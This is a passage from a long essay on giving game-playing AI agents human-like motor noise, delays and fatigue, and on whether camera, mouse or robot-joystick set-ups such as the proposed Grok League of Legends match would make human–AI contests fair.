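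If the belt speed and the player's timing error stay the same, the chance of failing is the same at every box. Flappy Bird doesn't get harder either, so this model predicts a constant chance of crashing at each pipe. But Isaksen and Nealen found that the chance of crashing fell steeply as the score rose in data from more than 175 million games on a website that hosts a version of Flappy Bird. They took this as evidence that people learn, and they produced a similar curve by simulating 50,000 players whose timing error shrank over ten games.

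The average chance of crashing could also fall without any learning. If some people have steadier timing than others, the less steady players crash early, and those still flying at the twentieth pipe are mostly the steadier ones. In either case, a designer who takes a single error value from a crowd of players will describe few of them well.

People also time a press less precisely after a longer wait. *Modelling Error Rates in Temporal Pointing* (Lee and Oulasvirta, 2016) therefore makes both the average error and its spread depend on how long the player waits for the target and how long the window stays open. An agent with a fixed *τ* would hit a beat five seconds away as reliably as a beat half a second away.

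### Noise that grows with the force of a movement

So far the designer has had to specify how much accuracy a person loses by hurrying. In the minimum-variance theory of movement, this loss follows from noise in the motor neurons that drive the muscles. These neurons fire irregularly, and the irregularity grows with the strength of the command. The standard deviation of a single neuron's firing rate is about 10% to 25% of its average. A fast movement needs stronger commands than a slow one over the same distance, so it is noisier.

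In the theory's simplest version, a list of numbers *x<sub>n</sub>* describes the arm at step *n*, including its position and speed. The next state is

*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *Ax<sub>n</sub>* + *B*(*u<sub>n</sub>* + *w<sub>n</sub>*)

Here *u<sub>n</sub>* is the command to the muscles and *w<sub>n</sub>* is random noise with a standard deviation of *c*|*u<sub>n</sub>*|, so doubling the command doubles the noise. *A* describes how the arm would keep moving without a command, and *B* describes how a command changes that movement. The theory assumes that the brain chooses the commands that make the final position as predictable as possible in the time available.

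This one assumption about noise reproduces several features of human movement. Simulated arms speed up and slow down smoothly, as real ones do, because abrupt changes require strong, noisy commands. They also slow down on tight curves. If a simulated arm moves as fast as it can while still hitting a target 95% of the time, its movement times follow Fitts's law. Halving or doubling the arm's inertia, or the speed at which its muscles respond, hardly changed the shape of a fast movement, so a game designer could use a rough model of an arm.

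The evidence for the theory is less conclusive than this list suggests. Smooth movements also save effort, and researchers have struggled to tell whether people move as they do to limit noise, effort or jerkiness. This uncertainty matters less for a game interface, which only has to produce errors like those people make.

It matters that the noise grows with the command. If noise were equally strong throughout a movement, errors would build up with time, and the fastest movement would be the most accurate. Adding a small random shift of the same average size to the pointer on every frame would therefore reward an agent for moving as fast as possible, whereas people become less accurate when they move faster.

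An interface that doesn't simulate muscles can use a simpler approximation, in which the spread of the endpoint grows with the average speed of the movement:

*σ* = *s* + *kD*/*T*

*D* is the distance, *T* the time the movement takes, *s* the scatter that remains even in a slow movement, and *k* a constant for the player.

### Simulated users

Researchers in human-computer interaction have built more complete models of people using a mouse, mainly to test designs without recruiting participants. Müller, Oulasvirta and Murray-Smith (2017), in *Control Theoretic Models of Pointing*, compared four models with recordings of real mouse users. One of them, the second-order lag, treats the pointer as if a spring pulled it towards the target while friction slowed it down:

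acceleration = *a*(*g* − *y*) − *b* × speed

where *y* is the pointer's position and *a* and *b* are constants. This gives a smooth path and sometimes an overshoot. But the path is the same every time, so a designer still has to add noise.

The equation also assumes that the person steers continuously. In *Intermittent control as a model of mouse movements* (2021), the simulated user predicts where the pointer will go and corrects only when what it sees differs greatly from the prediction. The model's settings came from people moving a mouse back and forth between two targets. Intermittent correction matters for a game interface because an error can do harm before it is corrected, whereas a program that corrects on every frame removes most of an error before it has any effect.

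In *A Simulation Model of Intermittently Controlled Point-and-Click Behaviour*, Do, Chang and Lee (2021) trained a simulated user by reinforcement learning, and removed parts of the model one at a time to see what each contributed. The full model accurately reproduced how long real users took, the path of their cursor and the distribution of their clicks around the target. The distribution of clicks is the most useful result for a designer, because it determines how often an agent would miss.

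Deciding when to click also causes errors. Park and Lee's *An Intermittent Click Planning Model* models how people choose the moment to click while still following a target with the pointer. In one of their two studies, the model explained 99% of the variation in error rates between conditions. This is an excellent fit to error rates, but not to individual clicks. A model can predict that people miss a certain target 8% of the time without predicting much about how a particular person misses it.

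The most realistic models include a body. One simulated upper body, with muscles and a model of perception, was trained by reinforcement learning to point at targets, follow them, press the correct button in response to a signal, and park a remote-controlled car with a joystick. In *Real-time 3D Target Inference via Biomechanical Simulation*, Moon, Liao and colleagues (2024) used simulated people with different limb sizes and postures to train a program that works out which target a real person is reaching for. That approach can work only if the simulated movements resemble human ones fairly closely.

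With a simulated arm, a game-playing agent would have to learn to control muscles as well as play the game. A designer could avoid this by training the arm first, fixing its behaviour, and letting the agent tell it only where to click. A larger concern is that all of these models may fit expert gamers poorly, because the models mostly describe ordinary users doing short laboratory tasks, where the target is obvious and nothing else needs attention.

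### A procedure for noisy clicks

A designer who wants human-like errors without a simulated arm could handle each click in five steps:

1. **Intended target.** The agent chooses a point on the screen and a movement time *T*. The interface measures the distance *D* from the pointer's current position.
2. **Movement.** The pointer travels for *T* seconds. The agent can't start another movement until it arrives.
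3. **Endpoint.** The interface draws the landing point from a normal distribution around the intended target, with *σ* = *s* + *kD*/*T*.
4. **Correction.** After a visual delay of perhaps 150 milliseconds, the agent learns where the pointer has landed. It can then click or make a second movement, which follows the same rules from the new position.
5. **Click.** The interface shifts the click by a random timing error. If the target has moved away in the meantime, the click misses.

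Suppose *s* is 2 pixels, *k* is 0.03 seconds, and the agent wants to hit a soldier 20 pixels wide from 400 pixels away. Counting only horizontal errors, a half-second movement has a spread of 26 pixels and lands on the soldier about 30% of the time. If the first movement lands 26 pixels off, a quarter-second correction has a spread of only 5 pixels and succeeds 95% of the time. Including the visual delay, both movements take 0.9 seconds. A single movement would have to last almost four seconds to be as accurate as the correction.

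The constants in this example are invented, but the total is close to the 1.01 seconds that Fitts's law gave earlier for the same distance and accuracy. The example therefore roughly reproduces the trade-off between speed and accuracy, although none of its steps uses Fitts's law.

The procedure works only if the visual delay in step 4 applies after every movement and the agent schedules its clicks in advance. Without a delay after each movement, the agent could split one long movement into many short ones, each starting from the pointer's actual position, and only the small error of the last one would remain. Scheduling is needed because people sometimes click too early, and if the agent sends each click at the moment it should take effect, the interface can only make it late.

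### Fitting the noise to one player

Game replays are a poor source for these settings. They show where a click landed but not where the player meant it to land, so a click on empty ground next to a soldier could be a miss or a deliberate order to move there. A better source is a separate test in which the player clicks marked targets of various sizes and distances, using their own mouse at their usual sensitivity, while software records the pointer's position many times a second.

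Most of the settings then come from the recording. The first stretch of each movement, until the pointer nearly stops, gives a distance, a duration and an error. Grouping these stretches by average speed and plotting the spread of their errors against speed gives a line with height *s* at zero speed and slope *k*. The pause before the next stretch gives the visual delay. A second test, in which the player presses a key as a moving marker crosses a line, gives the timing error.

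A few hundred movements are enough for a rough fit. With 200 movements at similar speeds, the standard error of the estimated spread is about 5%. The designer should set aside some recordings and check whether the simulated player misses as often and takes as long as the real one. If it misses as often but finishes sooner, its corrections are probably too quick or too exact.

The test should also include some pressure. If the team had tested only at a slow pace, the students who placed every Tetris piece correctly would have seemed to have no motor noise.

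### Training with noise or adding it afterwards

In its Quake III accuracy test, DeepMind made its agents miss more often without retraining them. A designer can also train the agent with noise from the start, and the two methods can give very different results.

An agent that trains with noise learns the average outcome of aiming at a point, including the misses. If *R*(*x*) is the reward for a click that lands at *x*, the value of aiming at *g* is the average of *R*(*g* + *e*) over all possible errors *e*. Suppose an agent whose clicks have a standard deviation of 10 pixels faces a choice like that of Irpan's archer. It can aim at a target 10 pixels wide for three points or one 60 pixels wide for two.

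| Noise | Target the agent chooses | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Small | 3.00 |
| Only in the test | Small | 1.15 |
| In training and test | Large | 1.99 |

An agent loses 1.85 points per shot when noise is added to its aim only in the test, but 1.01 when it has had the chance to adapt. The unadapted agent loses the other 0.84 points because it keeps making a choice that no longer makes sense with noisy aim. Adding noise only in the test therefore overstates how much exact aim is worth.

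An adapted agent would also leave margins for error. If a miss to the left would hit one of its own soldiers, it should aim slightly to the right of the target's centre. It should also drop manoeuvres that one bad click would ruin. AlphaStar used its workers to fight off Zerglings, which an agent trained with human-like noise would probably not have done.

Isaksen and colleagues built this kind of caution into their simulated puzzle players as a separate setting called awareness. A player with an awareness of 0 chooses moves as if every shot will go where it is aimed. At 1, the player allows for its actual error, and above 1 it is too careful. How much a player can adapt depends on the game as well as on the noise. In Puzzle Bobble, a player with more awareness prefers the middle of a cluster and avoids risky bounces. In Tetris, the setting made little difference, because good places for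 a piece are rarely next to each other and any misplaced piece does harm, so there is seldom a safer choice.

After millions of games, an agent is well adapted to its own motor noise, while a person may be overconfident about their accuracy. A designer could imitate an overconfident player by training the agent with half the noise it will face in the match.

### How noise changes the look of play

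Fujii, Sato and colleagues (2014), in *Autonomously Acquiring Video-Game Agent's Human-like behaviors with Biological Constraints*, trained agents with human limits to make them look less mechanical. The agents played Infinite Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and holes. Their limits were sensing errors, a delay, a form of tiredness, and a need to balance practising familiar actions against trying new ones. People then rated how human the agents looked.

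In *Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network*, Morita and Hosobe repeated the experiment with the first three limits, using both the Q-learning that Fujii and colleagues had used and a stronger learning method, DQN. They added random noise to what the agent saw, showed it the game four frames late and deducted points whenever it changed the keys it was pressing. They also tried a new limit, "confusion", which increased the noise and lengthened the delay to six frames when many enemies or other objects were close. Each agent practised for 50,000 games. Ten people aged 19 to 23, all experienced with Mario games, then watched a clip of about 20 seconds from each agent and one from a human player, and rated each clip from 1 to 7.

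| Player | How human it looked | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Q-learning with limits | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Q-learning with limits and confusion | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| DQN | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| DQN with limits | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| DQN with limits and confusion | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The limits made both kinds of agent look more human, though the DQN agent still seemed more skilled than the person. With ten raters and one short clip per player, a difference as small as that between 4.0 and 4.3 means little. The jump from 1.7 to 4.3 is more convincing, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from noise, because noise, delay and tiredness were added together.

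Morita and Hosobe also observed that agents trained with limits adapted to them, as expected. These agents jumped early and waited when there were too many enemies to get past safely, while those trained without limits dodged enemies at the last moment. Soares, in a thesis on Atari agents for testing games, likewise found signs that different limits, such as delays and skipped inputs, lead to different patterns of play.

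However, the noise in these Mario agents affected what they saw, not what they did. Sensory noise is reasonable to add to motor noise but is a poor replacement for it, because an agent can partly undo errors in what it sees. If each frame has a new, independent error, averaging nine frames cuts the error to a third. The agent can't average away an error in its own jump, because the jump has already happened.

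Removing an agent's precision after training can also make it look less human. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, report that people readily recognise game-playing programs by their pixel-perfect aim, but that without it the programs often become too weak to be believable. This may be because the programs keep attempting things that only exact aim makes possible. Retraining them with noise might preserve more of their skill.

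Some designers penalise movements that look unnatural without changing the agent's aim. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* describes agents that lost points for shaking or spinning the camera in 14 first-person games. The penalty reduced these movements by at least 84% in every game, but scores fell in nine of the 14, in one from 93.6 to 39.1. This kind of penalty suits a designer who wants natural-looking play, but it doesn't help make a contest fair because the agent can still aim exactly.

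### Skill and fatigue

Isaksen and Nealen represent skill with one number, the size of the timing error, and have it shrink with practice according to

*τ* = *A* + *B*(*n* + *E*)<sup>−*R*</sup>

where *n* is the number of games played, *E* stands for earlier experience, *R* is the rate of learning and *A* is the smallest error the player could ever reach. Most of the improvement comes early. For a one-button game, a single number is probably enough.

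A strategy or shooting game needs more than one overall noise setting. An expert might have less scatter than a beginner, notice a miss sooner, or know better when a quick, rough click will do. Each of these changes a different part of the procedure, so raising or lowering all the noise together would fail to separate them. An agent with an ordinary person's scatter and an expert's speed of correction would resemble neither. If the agent is to play against a professional, its settings have to come from professionals, because noise measured on office workers would handicap it unfairly.

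Fatigue needs its own setting because it changes during play. The "tiredness" in the Mario experiments deducts the same number of points for a change of keys in the first second as in the last, so it penalizes effort but doesn't make the agent less accurate as play goes on.

To make tiredness build up, an interface could keep a fatigue level *F* and update it every second:

new *F* = *r* × old *F* + *h* × inputs in that second

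It would then multiply the spread of every click by 1 + *F*. With *r* at 0.999 and *h* at 0.00005, the spread of an agent that makes four inputs a second rises towards a level 20% above where it started, and covers about two-thirds of that increase in 17 minutes. These values are illustrative. To choose real ones, a designer could repeat the aiming test at the start and end of a long session. If the player's scatter hardly changes over the length of a match, the agent doesn't need a fatigue setting.

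An agent trained with this rule would have a reason to save its inputs for important fights. People don't seem to do this, since many of their commands in StarCraft II are redundant. Even a realistic model of hand fatigue could therefore make an agent play unlike a tired person.

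## Would a camera, a mouse and a robot hand make the contest equal?

A simulated hand needs many settings, and a designer can get any of them wrong. Giving the agent the same equipment as the human player looks simpler. An agent that watches a monitor and moves a real mouse can't pick a unit from a list, and its equipment adds some delay without anyone programming it in. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match that would partly equalize the equipment.

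### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Musk announced that Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. The game resembles Dota 2, but each player's character is called a champion. *TLoL*, a post by a developer of earlier League of Legends agents, reproduces the two rules Musk set. Grok could see the monitor only through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and it could not react or click faster than a human.

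T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, replied that it was ready. Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, offered to discuss the idea, according to Sheep Esports (2025). Gogoi's *Elon Musk Challenges Pro League of Legends Team To Battle Grok AI* reports that Oriol Vinyals of the AlphaStar team suggested StarCraft instead, with a bonus challenge of having the AI operate the mouse and keyboard. The bonus challenge would go further than Musk's rules, which don't specify how Grok's commands reach the game.

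xAI did some work on the project. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* relays an account from Business Insider's sources that in late 2025 the company had a "war room", a team pulled together for months, to teach Grok the game. Outlook Respawn's *Musk Pulled Engineers Off Projects to Fix Grok's Gaming Knowledge* gives its goal as Challenger, the game's top rank.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have scheduled or played the match. Grok 5 was still unreleased on 10 November, when Musk predicted that it would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk's "best human team" may also no longer be T1, the defending champion, because the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming beat it in the semifinal and won the world championship on 14 November, according to Global Times'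 *BLG ends China's 5-year wait for League of Legends world title* (2026).

### What the camera changes

The camera rule would remove several advantages that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had because they received the state of the game as data. Grok would have to read a champion's health from a coloured bar, find an enemy standing behind another, and move the game's view to see a distant fight in detail.

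But a camera limited to 20/20 vision could still distinguish every pixel on a 24-inch monitor that is 1,920 pixels wide, viewed from 60 centimetres away. At that distance, a person with 20/20 vision can make out details about 0.17 millimetres across, or a sixtieth of a degree, and each pixel is 0.28 millimetres wide.

Even people with 20/20 vision see sharply only near the point they are looking at. If the rule allows Grok to see the whole picture sharply, it can take in all ten health bars and the minimap from a single frame, while a player has to look at them in turn. The rule could therefore be read more strictly, as holding Grok to the same limit as a person. Someone would then have to program a gaze point for Grok, like the one in the Atari agent of Lorenz and colleagues.

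### Equal latency and unequal dodges

In April 2026, T1's captain, Lee Sang-hyeok, known as Faker, discussed the match on Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Lee Sedol warned that Faker would be in great danger of losing without limits on Grok, because an AI doesn't have a human's reaction delay. Faker answered that the two sides would agree on a reaction-speed limit, according to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*. He said that a match against an AI that dodges everything instantly would be pointless, and that if reactions were equal, judgement and movement would decide the match.

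Exact clicks do help with movement, however. Players move a champion by clicking on the ground, often to dodge a missile. Suppose a missile arrives after 700 milliseconds and the champion needs 300 milliseconds to walk out of its path. The player's pointer is 400 pixels from a safe patch 200 pixels wide, and the player has an ordinary mouse throughput of 4.3 bits a second.

| Invented example: dodging a missile | Person | Agent with exact clicks |
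|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 250 ms | 250 ms |
| Moving the pointer | 370 ms | 0 ms |
| Walking clear | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Total | 920 ms | 550 ms |

The missile hits the person's champion and misses the agent's, although both players reacted equally fast. To escape, the person would have to move the pointer in 150 milliseconds, which requires a throughput of over 10 bits a second, more than twice the best that MacKenzie gives for a mouse. Good players can reduce the problem by keeping the pointer near their champion. If the pointer started 100 pixels away, the person's champion would get clear after about 690 milliseconds, barely in time. But a player can't keep the pointer there while aiming at an enemy across the screen. Limiting the agent's click rate wouldn't help, since a dodge needs only one click.

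Musk's second rule also treats human latency as a single number, although people react more slowly when they are busy making another choice. If Grok's latency never changes, its opponents can't slow it down by distracting it.

The rules also leave open how Grok's five champions would communicate. *TLoL* assumes that Grok would run five agents, one for each position. If one program watched all five monitors, it could order a joint attack without speech, while T1's players have to talk. The organisers could prevent this by running the agents on separate computers that could communicate only by speech. Identical copies would still share habits learned in training, as OpenAI Five's did.

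### Why a virtual mouse is still exact

An agent can play from pixels through a virtual mouse and keyboard, which is software that sends the computer the same signals as the real devices. The test suites *GameWorld* and *GTAGym* work this way. The day after Musk's challenge, Surya Dantuluri gave Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, a simple instruction to play League of Legends. *TLoL* quotes his verdict that the model clicked and typed fairly effectively, but latency kept it from winning. The model had to write out its reasoning and next action as text while the game continued.

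*TLoL* also observes that Claude's movement orders were imprecise and that it had trouble telling objects on the screen apart. This was one informal test of a model that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones, including Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so it is a poor guide to how well such agents play now. But it illustrates the kind of mistake an agent can make with a virtual mouse.

When an agent like this misses, it has usually chosen the wrong coordinates. If it specifies a point 812 pixels across and 433 down, the pointer goes exactly there. Some games accept only relative movements, such as 120 pixels to the right, and the computer's mouse settings may scale these. But they scale the same movement by the same amount every time, so the agent can learn to compensate.

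A person can see a target perfectly and still miss it. An agent with a virtual mouse misses mainly because it sees or reasons badly, and better training can fix both. Claude's poor aim might have made a 2025 match look fair in this respect, but a later model under the same rules could click perfectly. A camera makes targets slightly harder to locate, but it adds no error to the movement that follows.

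### A robot with a joystick

With a real controller, the agent's commands have to pass through a machine that takes time to move and can go wrong. Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the game programmer John Carmack, built such a machine for Atari games, and Carmack presented it at the Upper Bound conference in 2025. The company's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) describe a camera pointed at the screen of an Atari 2600+, a modern version of the old console, and a laptop on which the agent learned as it played. Carmack's main complaint about ordinary Atari research was that the game pauses until the agent acts.

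The team tried two ways of sending actions to the console. In one, a circuit board connected to the joystick socket sent electrical signals directly. In the other, a device called the Robotroller used three motors to move a real joystick and press its button. The motors delayed the agent's actions and made them more variable.

The motors also produced actions the agent hadn't chosen. Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for the talk, mention firing to the side in Atlantis, a game in which the player defends a city with three guns. Pressing the button alone fires the middle gun, and pressing it with the joystick pushed sideways fires one of the outer two. If the joystick and the button don't move at the same moment, the wrong gun can fire. An agent that receives only the screen image may then attribute the motors' mistake to its choice of action. Keen Technologies therefore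 recommended also giving the agent its last selected action, which most Atari agents don't receive.

Delay hurt some learning programs much more than others. Older methods that learn directly which actions earn reward got steadily worse as the delay grew, quickly in Breakout and slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the strongest recent programs failed badly because they predict what will happen next and assume that each action takes effect at once. A queue of waiting actions, like the one Firoiu and colleagues used in Melee, would restore much of their performance. Keen Technologies wanted a more robust solution than a queue that matches the delay, and a motor's delay does vary between movements.

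The hardware also failed. The first motors had plastic gears that wore out, and the robot's jerky movements damaged joysticks that people use for years. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version whose motors have metal gears and move more smoothly. If a motor draws too much current, software stops the movement and briefly cuts the power. The system costs less than $1,000, and the robots ran for weeks without breaking.

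### How fast and how reliable the robot was

Javed and colleagues measured the robot's response time by showing one of 18 markers on the screen, each standing for a joystick action. A timer ran from when the software chose the marker until the joystick sent the right signal. The response took about 165 milliseconds, including the time to display the marker, photograph it, recognise it and move the joystick. Each measurement was an average of 30 trials.

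The paper calls the robot's 165-millisecond delay comparable to a typical human reaction time, and Carmack's notes give an average of over 160 milliseconds for people on online reaction tests. But those tests usually involve a single response to a single signal, and people are slower when they have to choose among several responses. Berner and colleagues used about 250 milliseconds for a typical person. The 165 milliseconds also exclude the time a neural network needs to choose an action in a real game, so the robot's total delay while playing was probably closer to a person's.

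The agent could change its action 15 times a second, or 900 times a minute. Many of those decisions may have left the joystick where it was, but the physical set-up doesn't guarantee a human action rate.

Agents learned six games directly on the robot, for five and a half hours at a time, and improved at all of them. Javed and colleagues then tested agents that had practised for six hours, both on the robot they had practised on and on another built to the same design. All six did worse on the unfamiliar robot, especially in games that need exact timing. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball.

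If a motor always moves slightly late, the agent can learn to start earlier, and the error disappears from its play. The agent can't correct for random variation this way because it can't know in advance which movements will be late. The steady near misses in Pong suggest that the two robots differed mostly in their consistent errors. In a further experiment on two games, agents that kept learning on the new robot improved, which fits this explanation.

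People also learn the quirks of their own hands and equipment, but they are still limited by the variation that remains after years of practice. Average response time doesn't measure that variation, so a robot whose average exactly matches a person's might still time its actions far more reliably.

### Choosing the robot

An Atari joystick is also a weaker test than a mouse would be. Javed and colleagues programmed the motors to move to preset positions for 18 possible actions, so the robot never had to aim. With a mouse it would have to aim, and the dodge in the earlier example would at least take the time needed to move the pointer across the screen.

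An agent's speed and accuracy with a real mouse would depend on the robot moving it. If a robot can return the mouse to the same spot within 0.05 millimetres, and the pointer moves one pixel for every 1/800 of an inch the mouse travels, the error is about 1.6 pixels. Nearly every click would land on a soldier 20 pixels wide. With strong motors, the robot could also move much faster than a human arm. A cheap robot with loose joints might do worse than any player, but both robots would satisfy a rule that the agent must use a real mouse.

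The keyboard raises the same difficulty. A robot hand with five fingers has to reach for distant keys, but a machine with a small motor above every key does not. The Robotroller already has a motor used only to press the button. To make the match fair, the organisers would have to limit the robot's speed, scatter and number of fingers, much as they would for a simulated arm.

Even an agent that will use a real robot arm is hard to train without a simulated one. A robot plays in real time, so the usual 200 million frames of Atari practice would take more than a month without a break, according to Carmack's notes. An agent with as much experience as AlphaStar, up to 200 years of play, would have to learn mostly in software. *TLoL* says that serious training for League of Legends would be far easier with Riot's help, ideally with a version of the game that runs offline. *Sim2Real Reinforcement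 Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, a project with a robot that moves an arcade joystick, includes the robot's movement delay in the training simulation. If the simulation gets the delay or the noise wrong, the agent may be as unprepared for the match as the Pong player was for the unfamiliar robot.

A robot hand as fast and as imprecise as a professional's would still let the agent divide its attention freely. The network in Physical Atari receives the whole game screen in every frame, with the edges as sharp as the centre. A single mouse forces an agent to make its movements one after another, but the agent doesn't have to choose its responses one at a time, as the people in Pashler's experiments did. It could choose its next five clicks while the robot was still making the first.

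## Which set of limits would match a human, and how could one tell?

A robot hand slows an agent's movements but doesn't limit its attention, so a designer who wants to match a human closely has to combine several limits. Adding them one at a time tends to fail, because an agent trained to win exploits whatever advantages remain, and because each limit changes the effects of the others.

### How limits interact

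Suppose a designer gives an agent the 5% error rate that Liu suggested, but no action cap. The agent can send every click twice, 45 milliseconds apart, and if the errors are independent, both clicks miss only 0.25% of the time. Under a cap of 22 actions in five seconds, sending every click twice would leave it with only 11 different orders, so the error rate would begin to limit what it can do.

Several limits together can also make an agent slower than a person. SkillCraft players took 720 milliseconds to act after shifting to a new place. If a designer locks the agent out for that long after each shift, delays its reactions by 250 milliseconds and makes its pointer travel for another 400, the agent needs 1,370 milliseconds to do the same thing.

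Averages also hide how people's performance changes with the situation. *Artificial Stupidity*, which collects human limits that designers could build into machines, includes Hick's law. Under this law, the time people take to choose rises linearly with the entropy, or uncertainty, of the alternatives. People take longer to choose among eight equally likely orders, which have three bits of entropy, than between two, which have one. An agent with a fixed delay takes the same time over both choices. A good specification would therefore describe relationships like this one as well as averages.

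It would also have to name a person or a group. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that children, elderly people, amateurs and professionals play the same game differently, and they cite a study of a shooter in which skill was the factor that most distinguished players' styles. Taking the best value on each measure from a group of professionals would be a mistake, because the agent would have one player's reactions, another's aim and a third's APM, a combination that perhaps no person has.

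### How strict should the limits be?

Canaan and colleagues list seven dimensions in which a match can be unequal. Two of them, input and output, cover what a player can see and do, and nearly all the limits designers have tried fall under these. The others are experience, knowledge compiled by others, computing power, emotions such as fear, and common sense. People have the advantage in common sense. Someone who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar game can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid. But in experience, nobody can match the 200 years of play behind a single AlphaStar agent. They conclude that a completely fair match would require a system equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a full history of human experiences.

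Most designers do not need limits that match a human in every respect. Canaan and colleagues note that contests between people usually equalise input and output, for example through weight classes, but treat differences in knowledge, calculation and composure as part of skill. A designer could treat an agent the same way and count its long practice as part of its skill.

Canaan and colleagues also warn that insisting on a robot arm would distract researchers from other problems. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, and an arm wouldn't have made it a better Go player. But placing a stone takes no skill. In StarCraft II, manual skill affects who wins, so leaving out the arm is reasonable only if software imposes limits similar to an arm's.

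Some commenters on Korzekwa's analysis favored limits that match a human player's as closely as possible. One suggested giving the agent screen images and a mouse pointer with momentum, which it would have to push as an arm does. Another replied that the agent would end up playing the same way and would only need more computing power to learn. The reply is probably right unless the pointer also has random motor noise, which training cannot remove.

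A former semi-professional StarCraft player among the commenters thought the whole debate about APM was misguided. Professionals can switch between control groups at 600 APM, so the player argued that their hands are fast enough to command single units, but that they don't have time to work out which commands to give. The player expected an agent with human hands to make most of the same "inhuman" moves, and critics to then complain about some other inequality. This is a good argument against treating finger speed as the main human limit. But switching between control groups takes no aiming, and by Fitts's law a person needs time to hit a small target even after deciding to click on it.

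Another commenter argued that nobody can measure a StarCraft player's dexterity separately from their thinking, since every click is also a decision. The commenter proposed estimating the human level and setting the agent's limits somewhat lower, as Liu also recommends. If the agent still wins, its decisions must have been better.

That conclusion follows only if the agent is below human level in every physical respect. Halving AlphaStar's action cap hardly weakened it against other agents. An agent with exact aim and free selection may still be more dexterous than a professional, even at half the professional's APM. A defeat would also be hard to interpret, because the agent might have had better judgement but too little speed to use it. A slow player should also avoid armies that need constant attention, so the agent's strategies may be of little use to a fast player.

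Other commenters would choose limits for the strategies they produce, whether or not humans have the same limits. One proposed a single delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds, arguing that fast, exact clicks help little if they take effect late, so the agent would have to plan further ahead and its games would be more interesting to watch. A reply pointed out that human players also look for edge cases the designers never intended, so an agent barred from finding its own would face different incentives from theirs. The delay would also do less than its supporter hoped, because Firoiu and colleagues' Melee agents partly overcame their delays by predicting the present state of the game, and half a second makes little difference to an attack planned a minute ahead.

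Setting the AI's limits below human ability seems most practical for a match meant to compare decisions. A designer with poor measurements of human ability can leave a wider margin, but the margin has to cover aim, selection, attention and timing as well as the rate of actions.

### A budget in bits per second

If people are limited mainly by how fast they can think, a designer could try to limit an agent's thinking directly, with a single budget in bits per second. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and a choice among *N* such options carries log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits.

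AlphaStar has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step, which makes 86 bits per action. Its cap allows 22 actions in five seconds, so it could send at most

86 × 22/5 ≈ 380 bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, whether people are typing, memorising cards or playing video games.

These two figures measure different things. Zheng and Meister illustrate the difference with a fast typist, who makes ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, that would be 48 bits a second. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the actual rate is about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

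The figure of 380, like the typist's 48, is a ceiling. It would be AlphaStar's real throughput only if the agent used all 10<sup>26</sup> options equally often and the situation fully determined each choice. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information a message contributes to predicting an action from the message's nominal rate, which it calls an "alphabet ceiling". People have a high ceiling too. The 2017 StarCraft II controls, which resemble a person's, offer about 10<sup>8</sup> options, or 27 bits per action. At AlphaStar's action rate, that is 117 bits a second, so AlphaStar's ceiling is about three times the human one, rather than 38 times.

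Zheng and Meister define throughput as mutual information:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

*H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about what a player will do in the next second. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once the context *C* is known, meaning the task and everything that has happened so far. This remainder is counted as noise.

Suppose an agent gives one of eight orders, each equally often. If the situation determines which one, each order carries three bits. If two orders are always equally good and the agent picks between them at random, one of those bits is noise and the order carries two. At AlphaStar's ceiling of 22 orders in five seconds, the agent's throughput is about 13 bits a second in the first case and 9 in the second. An agent with that ceiling could therefore have the same throughput as a person. Researchers would have to analyse AlphaStar's choices to find its actual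 throughput.

The estimate for StarCraft players is also rough. Zheng and Meister start from a professional's peak of 1,000 APM and count each action as one bit, like a typed letter, which gives 16.7 bits a second. They consider this generous because players use a few keys over and over. But the estimate treats a mouse click like a keypress, and a click also picks a place on the screen. Their figures for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for choosing between responses in a laboratory to 30–50 for recognising objects.

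Even with better estimates, a budget in bits would ignore many of the differences between an agent and a person. It doesn't restrict delay, since an agent can send a few bits immediately, and it doesn't restrict precision. An order to attack one of 12 equally likely enemies carries 3.6 bits, so a budget of 10 bits a second allows 167 such orders a minute. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured a mouse throughput of 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second. At that rate, a person can click on enemies 20 pixels wide and 100 pixels apart between 110 and 150 times a minute. If the enemies overlap so that only five pixels of each are visible, this falls to between 65 and 90 clicks a minute. The agent can still give 167 orders a minute, because it is still choosing among 12 enemies.

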